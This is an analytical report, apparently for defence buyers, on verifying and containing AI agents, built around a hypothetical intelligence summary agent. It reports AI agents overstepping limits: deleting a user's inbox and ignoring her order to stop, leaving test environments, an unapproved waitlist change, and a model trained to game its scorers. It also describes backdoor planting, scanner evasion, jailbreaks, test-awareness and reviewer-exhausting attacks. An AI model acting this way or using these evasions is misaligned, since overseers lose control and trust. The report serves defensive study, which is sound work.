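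The equivalent check for a model would be to repeat its training. This requires the developer's data and code, which are usually secret, and, for a frontier model, an enormous amount of computing. Even then, the new model might not match the original, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and small differences can grow during a long training run. Developers can fix the order, but this usually slows training down.

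Quantising a model is far quicker than training one, yet few publishers make even quantisation easy to repeat. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler and settings in enough detail to meet their standard. They then tried to rebuild files from four collections that disclosed more, but could not reproduce any of the main files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The main obstacle was therefore missing information. A single compiler setting made the results agree across all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

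When untampered copies can differ from one another, an attacker can hide changes among the differences. In these tests, evenly scattered tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as normal variation, and the statistical check failed to detect one targeted change.

A cheaper way to check training would be for the developer to save the model at regular intervals and let an inspector repeat a random sample of the segments in between. This works poorly if the tampering is rare. Suppose that an attacker interfered with 10 of 10,000 segments. An inspector who repeats 26 per cent of them has a chance of about

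0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

of missing all ten. Catching the attacker 95 per cent of the time would therefore mean repeating about a quarter of the training run. Even a perfect repetition would reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned documents in the agreed data.

### What defence buyers require

US defence rules on provenance currently emphasise record-keeping, and some of the most relevant requirements depend on a framework that Congress ordered for 2026 and later. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering model weights, poisoned data and tampering. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then add the framework to its contract rules and its cybersecurity certification for contractors. Under the act, the framework binds contractors only after the department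 has done this.

A department instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers software written with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code. This partly addresses Thompson's problem. If a coding model later turns out to be compromised, the department can find the programs that were written with it, but it can't tell from the record which of them contain a flaw.

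In October the department also issued contract language that may require suppliers to provide documentation about their models and, for some uses, information about training. The language is meant to enforce the Trump administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. These documents might help someone investigate where a model came from, but they do not prove that the delivered file is the model they describe.

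The CISA and G7 lists are voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security. Allied forces may therefore benefit more from the law when they buy ordinary commercial software than when they commission their own.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Signatures and attestation depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

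The announcement does not specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, so it does not show that any signing scheme is broken. A US government statement of 2 December did not identify the affected systems either. The government found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. That wording does not rule out a narrow threat, such as an attack on one defence supplier, but officials might have chosen it out of ordinary caution.

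AI had already helped to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes the attack, which did not affect any system in use.

If an attacker broke the signature scheme a developer uses, the attacker could sign altered weights in the developer's name, and an agency's signature check would succeed. An agency that kept its own record of the hashes of approved files could still detect a replaced file, as long as the hash function remained secure. The record would not help with a new update, because the agency would have no earlier hash to compare it with.

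Hardware may be the slowest part to fix. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that the cryptography in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components that attestation relies on, may be hard to update during a device's lifetime, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency also told owners of national security systems to list the signatures they depend on and require quantum-resistant protection when they buy equipment. New commercial national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and agencies must phase out older systems that can't run them by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.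 An agency that buys servers for the summary agent before then without checking how their chips sign attestations may have to replace them within a few years.

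## What testing can show about a model

A model whose weights have a perfect record of origin may still skip reports about the bridge. The staff have to run the model or examine its weights to find out how it behaves, and they can test for three things.

A capability test measures whether the model can do the work. The staff could give the summary agent the reports from fifty past nights and count how many of the important sightings reach the draft. In a resistance test, somebody attacks the model, for example by hiding instructions in some of those reports. A search for hidden behaviour tries to find a trigger that nobody has described, or traces of one inside the model.

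| Test | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do this work on material like the test material | How it does on unfamiliar material |
| Resistance to attack | These particular attacks fail | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
| Hidden behaviour | The model has no backdoor of the kind the method can find | Every other kind of backdoor |

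Even capability scores need careful interpretation. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and put the model about eight months behind. Models can also find answers that testers did not mean them to have. In transcripts of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online.

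### What 10,000 clean trials establish

Suppose that the staff run the summary agent on 10,000 test cases and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound, and a quick way to get it is to divide three by the number of clean trials. An agent that failed at this rate would fail 300 times in a million actions. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

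The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same report provide little more evidence than one trial. A backdoor breaks this assumption because the attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Suppose the trigger is a particular string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible strings, so testing a billion random ones every second for a century would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the trigger. The 10,000 clean trials therefore provide practically no evidence about this trigger, although they are good evidence about the agent's ordinary errors.

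Testers can do much better if they guess what an attacker would care about. If the staff listed 200 types of vehicle and 500 places, a program could insert a sighting of each vehicle at each place into otherwise ordinary reports and check whether the sighting appears in the draft. Running all 100,000 cases would take a lot of computing but is feasible. If the backdoor worked only half the time, like the best one that Hu and colleagues planted, five runs of each case would still catch it 97 per cent of the time. But the tests would miss a trigger that also required a particular date, or a phrase that only the attacker knows.

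### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

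The first method uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the model that looks for a valid signature in the digits of each input. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and cryptographers assume that nobody can forge one in a reasonable amount of time. Even a tester who had seen several inputs that pass the check could not make a new one.

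This guarantee holds only against testers who submit inputs and read the answers. An engineer with the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. To distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, a tester would have to solve mathematical problems that specialists believe no efficient program can solve. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

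Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This is fair when the supplier has full control of training. It does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has planted an undetectable one in a large language model. To use a backdoor, the attacker also needs a way to get a specially altered input to the model.

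Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who can only poison training data are in a weaker position. A poisoning attack trains the model on examples with and without the trigger so that it learns to tell them apart. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a key designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

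The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident. An agency that has just received a model has none, so the result is more useful after an attack than before one. The proof also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, either of which an insider or a hostile supplier could do.

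### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained both clean and backdoored models. Research teams used some of these models to develop detectors, then submitted the detectors for testing on models the teams had not seen.

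The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but works best on small models and when known clean and poisoned models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It takes much more computing, but was arguably more successful as the models grew.

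NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) describes one round that used Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta. The best detector from each of four teams separated the clean and poisoned models perfectly. However, NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were no better than guessing.

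Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made only a small difference to how well most detectors performed. The finding is still a concern, because an unreliable backdoor needs less poisoned data and can work often enough to take over a busy agent.

False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors flag as backdoors. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts too, so an alarm may point to a real weakness even if nobody planted it.

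Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores on Llama 2 seem to contradict this, but those models had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, which are the easiest kind of backdoor to find. The programme did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models or agents, so it never tested anything like the models on GenAI.mil. It also found no way to be sure of removing a backdoor after it was found.

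### Exercises with a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a hidden goal in a model and ask people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers, then gave it to four teams that did not know the goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team did not find it. Like an agency that rents a hosted model, it could only send the model prompts.

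Finding a trigger is also less useful if nobody can recognise it. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which entrants tried to recover 16 triggers planted in an image-recognition model. 100 people then tried to identify each recovered image from eight options. For one of the best entries, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 3 per cent recognised an apple, fewer than guessing would produce.

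### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a practical scanner for open-weight models. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets the model to produce text freely, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output. The scanner needs the model's weights but not its training data, and the user does not have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

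*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Where the backdoor produced a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 trials.

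How far an official should trust a scan result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models. Among a million models, it would flag 880 with backdoors and about 20,000 without, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real. A clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, but only for the kind of backdoor the scanner was built to find. The 1 in 1,000 and 2 per cent figures are invented for illustration.

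Other kinds of poisoning can escape detection completely. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a published scanner on 18 models that attackers had poisoned to give slanted answers on a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them because it was designed to detect triggers, even though fragments of the slanted content appeared in the text it drew from all 18. A summary agent trained to give one partner's reports too little weight would probably pass such a scan.

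The method also works poorly if the model rarely mentions the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 unprompted texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a scanner that examines a model's weights without running the model. In two small models, the scanner recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. When the attacker trained backdoors to avoid this particular check, the scanner recovered neither of the two triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Traces remained in the weights, so a revised scanner might find them, but an attacker might then train against that scanner too. This gives an agency some reason to keep the details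 of its own scanners secret.

Most of these experiments use different models and backdoors, which makes the methods hard to compare. *ToxScreen* (2026) attempts to fix this with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its testers have the weights but not the training data, as an agency would if it downloaded a model. Simple searches through individual tokens found triggers that a more elaborate search for harmful prompts missed.

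### Looking inside a running model

Engineers can also monitor the model's internal calculations while it works. They train a probe, a simple formula that uses some of the numbers in these calculations to estimate whether a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC score above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random triggered case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the probes worked without any example of the trigger.

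Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models, using examples that included the triggers. The average score was 99.8 per cent when the harmful response came immediately after the trigger, but 86.5 per cent when it could appear anywhere later in the text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also found that methods of this kind do well on simple triggers and less well on complex ones.

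Detecting a trigger does not necessarily let engineers disable the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off did not always stop the change of language. Other features, later in the models' computation, did control it.

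The access that each method needs depends on how the supplier delivers the model.

| Method | Access it needs | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Any account | Good evidence about common errors | Practically none about a rare trigger |
| TrojAI's best language-model detectors | Weights, and known clean and poisoned models to learn from | No mistakes on the test set | Near chance at worst on less reliable backdoors |
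| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 found | The model may not have memorised the trigger |
| Khilar's weight check | Weights | 14 of 14 found | 0 of 2 after the attacker adapted |
| Internal probes | The model's internal numbers while it runs | Above 99 per cent on simple backdoors | Complex triggers |

With a hosted model, the agency can run only the first row of checks unless the supplier cooperates. A supplier under suspicion could run the other checks itself, but the agency would have to trust it to report the results truthfully.

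### Government evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its rules. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

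The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to a copy that an agency might download. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI called them preliminary, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported.

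CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, and found that it agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent when asked in English. An intelligence staff that uses the model to read Chinese documents would therefore learn little from a test in English.

The best result for a Chinese model is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against one task. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The comparison favoured the American models because CAISI left their companies' external protections switched on, while the Chinese models had none. It therefore fairly reflects what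 an agency would get from each, but does not measure the weights alone. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, did badly against the stronger attackers in the Google DeepMind experiment, so the good result against public attacks may be only weak evidence of security.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking ability and safeguards. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

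### Weak resistance and sabotage

These evaluations measured ability, cost, safeguards, political slant and resistance to attack, and none reported a search for a backdoor. Treating the 12-fold difference in hijacking as evidence that DeepSeek sabotaged its model would go well beyond the data.

Developers make models resistant by training them against attacks, and a developer that does less of this training will produce a more vulnerable model without any harmful intent. Deliberately making a model follow anyone's planted instructions would also be an odd form of sabotage, since China's opponents could exploit it as easily as China could. But it would look like carelessness, so the possibility can't be ruled out. In *ToxScreen*, some of the poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general. Unusual weakness might therefore justify a closer search for a backdoor, but it is at most a hint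 because it has so many innocent causes.

Evidence of sabotage would instead be something like a narrow trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour in a way that helps somebody, and that is absent from the model it was built on. Testers who found one would still need the developer's records, or equally good evidence, to show who planted it and why. Resistance to attack does not rule out sabotage, so GLM-5.2 could have contained a backdoor even if it had withstood all 31 public attacks.

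The distinction affects what an agency should do. If a model is merely easy to hijack, staff might still use it on vetted documents and limit it to a few tools. If its developer has sabotaged it, they should stop using it and re-examine everything else from that developer.

### Models that behave differently under test

All of these results are about how a model behaves during testing. Test material often has recognisable features, such as invented names, tidy documents and an inbox that contains only the problem. A model may be more cautious when it encounters these features than it would be in normal use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training rewards models for good behaviour in artificial settings, and they may learn to behave well in settings of that kind. An attacker could also exploit the difference between testing and real use by making a backdoor depend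 on something that exists only on the real network.

If the model can tell tests from real work, 10,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests. It could still fail at any rate in use, and more trials of the same kind would not rule that out.

Testers can make a test harder to distinguish from real use. The staff could replay real reports from past nights through the same software, with the same tools and database, and add a few known sightings to check. They could also compare the agent's drafts in the test with those from its first weeks of use. A large difference would be a warning, although a backdoor set to activate on one particular night would not produce one. Testing the whole agent could also expose a backdoor that is active only when the model has tools. Baek and colleagues found that published experiments on agents define success in different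 ways and often do not record everything the agent did, so an agency can rarely rely on somebody else's test.

### New versions

A test result applies only to the version tested. New weights can differ from the old ones far more than the malicious release of postmark-mcp differed from the harmless releases before it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, staff need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the supplier updates the model every month, that comes to about 36,000 trials a year. Rerunning the old version's tests is a sensible start because changed answers show where to look, but it will miss faults that those tests don't cover.

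A model's behaviour can also change without a new version number. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai seemed to serve that form, and warned that the same model might behave differently on another company's service. Some platforms use a router, a program that picks a model for each request according to cost, speed or difficulty. Lotfi and Karim warn that an attacker can word a request so that the router sends it to a cheaper model with weaker protections. Staff who test only the best model on such a platform may therefore receive answers from a model they have not tested.

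## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Tests can't rule out a hidden trigger, and a capable attacker may invent a new prompt injection. Even if the staff can't show that every part of the summary agent is safe, they can restrict what it can reach so that a failure does less damage.

Operators can limit what information an agent can read, what actions it can take and how fast it can act. For example, they might let it read one region's sightings instead of the whole database, and send its draft to only one analyst.

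A rate limit might cap the agent at 300 searches a night. If each search returns up to 50 rows and the database has a million, a hijacked agent would need at least 67 nights to read everything, which gives staff time to notice odd searches. The cap would not stop the agent from omitting a sighting.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow limits written in its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete would have protected the messages whatever the model did.

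### The allied guidance on AI agents

At the end of April 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They included the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and NSA (2026) recommended the advice to defence organisations. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

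| Risk | Meaning | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so a compromised component can keep using an old approval |
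| Behaviour | The agent does something its owners did not intend | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user without the authority to order it asks |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | One agent invents a result, others accept it, and a malicious tool then spreads instructions among them |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show which one erred |

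At the design stage, the agencies want developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to all others. Developers should also set limits on an agent's planning in advance and build in points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse its work. Controls should overlap, so that if one fails, the whole system is not exposed.

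The agencies recommend checking the origin of each component from an outside supplier, consulting software bills of materials, and allowing only tools and versions on an approved list. Tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the software should automatically reduce its permissions, and no agent should be able to expand its own permissions.

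The agencies advise organisations to deploy an agent in phases, granting few permissions at first and adding more as evaluations support them. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. High-risk agents should run in separate parts of the network and be unable to write to the logs.

Once the agent is in use, a central service should check its identity and permissions at every request. Operators should monitor its tool requests and memory as well as its output, and set limits that interrupt long-running tasks. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

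This advice is sensible, but the agencies do not rank their many recommendations or estimate how much each one helps. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Some measures may also be weaker than they look. For example, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, but different models tend to fail on the same tasks, so their agreement provides less assurance than it would if their errors were independent.

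The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The summary agent meets neither condition, because it reads secret reports and affects what a commander knows. But the agencies also explain how to supervise high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's role. The recommendation therefore probably applies to organisations that are just starting to use agents. Even then, an agency whose first agent handles intelligence reports has not followed it.

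### Controls on the summary agent

| Control | In the summary agent | A threat it stops | A threat it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account and key | An intruder queries the database with a key stolen from another agent | An attacker hijacks the summary agent, whose requests carry its genuine identity |
| Least privilege (only the access the task requires) | It can read one region's sightings and change nothing | A hijacked agent adds false sightings | It leaves a real sighting out of the draft |
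| Approved-tool list | It can use one report reader and one database connector, at fixed versions | It picks a rogue search tool with an attractive description | The approved connector has a hidden fault |
| Isolation | It has no route to the internet | An altered package sends reports to an attacker | Staff import a report that contains hostile text |
| Separation of untrusted text from commands | The model that reads reports has no tools | A report tells the agent to look up patrol routes and copy them into the draft | A report describes a sighting that never happened |
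| Logging | A store that the agent cannot alter records every search and result | The agent skips a search and hides the fact | The commander acts before anyone reads the log |
| Rollback | Staff can restore the previous version of the agent | A bad update stays in use | The commander has already acted on a faulty draft |

Separating untrusted text from commands inside a model is hard. The agencies recommend arranging the model's input in a clear order of priority, but the model may still obey a hostile sentence in a report. A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the reports and can only fill in a form with fields for vehicle, place and time. Ordinary software rejects any entry that is in the wrong format or not on a fixed list. The second model has the search tool but receives only the forms, so the hostile sentence never reaches it. Useful details that don't fit the form, such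 as a patrol's doubts about what it saw, don't reach it either.

A separate identity lets the staff cut off the agent without locking out an analyst, and lets investigators tell the agent's actions from the analyst's. It is less useful when agents pass work to one another. Lotfi and Karim point out that a common protocol for this identifies only the immediate caller. If an agent at a higher headquarters asked the summary agent to run a search, the database's log would record the summary agent, not whoever requested the search.

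Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that isolation takes work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability inside the isolated environment. Isolation can also fail. Several developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and reached outside systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

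Rollback works only for reversible changes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes in Australia. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and then could not undo the change.

Most permission systems check one request at a time, but a series of permitted actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. Lotfi and Karim give the example of an agent that manages a mobile network and repeatedly lowers the priority of the emergency services. Each change passes its check, but together they make the network miss its deadline for restoring that service.

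None of the controls in the table prevents the summary agent from omitting a sighting, because leaving things out is part of writing a summary. The agencies also recommend making agents cite the sources of their main points, which could help here. Ordinary software could then list every uncited report that mentions the bridge, and the analyst could read those few instead of several hundred. This would work only if the staff already knew that the bridge mattered.

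### What a human reviewer can see

Before making a change, an agent often asks a person to approve it, but the person may not have enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. One such request was to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. People seldom report the occasions when approval works, so these numbers don't show how often it fails.

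*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a request sometimes lacks the fact needed to judge whether it is safe. For example, sending a draft to a partner agency is harmless unless an earlier step put patrol routes into it. The paper also cites research showing that the software can carry out a different action from the one a person approved. The allied agencies' advice to sign authorised commands cryptographically would help prevent this, because the software could reject a command that had changed since its approval.

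*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that requests show whether the user could recover from an action. A reviewer could then distinguish deleting a backed-up file from deleting the only copy.

### How well people review requests

Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, ran the largest experiment on whether users reject an agent's dangerous requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated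 check, which it was about to make the default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a soldier on a live network would. They missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. They caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so adding their reviews to it would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

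People did much better in Yan's experiment, which involved 113 participants with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54 per cent. The sessions were short, and the actions had everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something, which probably made them easier to judge than computer commands.

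A third group in the same experiment wrote standing rules in advance. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. Most of the rules its members chose told the software to ask them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests do not necessarily make people more careful. This complicates the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats a reviewer's attention as limited. The paper argues that a person who would read five requests about risky actions carefully will approve a malicious one out of habit if they receive 300. That may well be true over a long shift.

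Asking users to approve larger decisions may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some presumably wanted the work done differently, but they were at least reading the plans.

An attacker can also target the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A hijacked agent could send hundreds of routine requests before the harmful one. A cap on requests per hour would make this harder, as long as the agent stops when it reaches the cap.

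### Army Cyber Command's gradual approach

Army Cyber Command starts its agents under tight limits and intends to loosen them. Task Force Lexington trains each agent in an isolated environment before letting it work on the Army's network. By August 2026 the command had 17 agent teams searching the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, said at the time that no agent could accept risk on its own behalf.

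At US Army Cyber Command, people retrain the agents after mistakes, and a governance board decides task by task what the agents may do alone, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. People still checked all the agents' work in October, but Eubank said the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He added that so far none of the agents had strayed, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

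The command has a strong incentive to loosen the limits. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Much of that gain would disappear if an officer had to check every step.

The gradual approach follows the allied guidance, although defending a military network is not a low-risk place to start. Public accounts do not describe how much evidence the board requires, so it is harder to judge whether its decisions are sound. Eubank said in April that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it uses (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

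Eubank also said that the command treats each agent like a human operator. This is a reasonable way to set initial limits, but a good record is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. If retraining changes the model's weights, the earlier record belongs to a different version. Agents that share a model may also share a weakness, so the clean records of 17 teams may not be independent evidence.

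### The cost in speed

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove the speed the military buys agents for. An agent that needs approval can act no faster than the officer who gives it. Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at DISA, argues that people cannot remain involved in every decision when adversaries use AI, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. Eubank told Breaking Defense that it was "just unrealistic" to tell defenders to patch faster.

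This is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but it hardly applies to several of the other controls. Read-only access and a fixed list of tools barely slow the summary agent down.

Hermann would extend an AI system's authority in stages. People would first approve each defensive rule the system proposes, and later let some rules take effect immediately. He said in June that the department was not ready for AI to make such decisions alone at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the AI.

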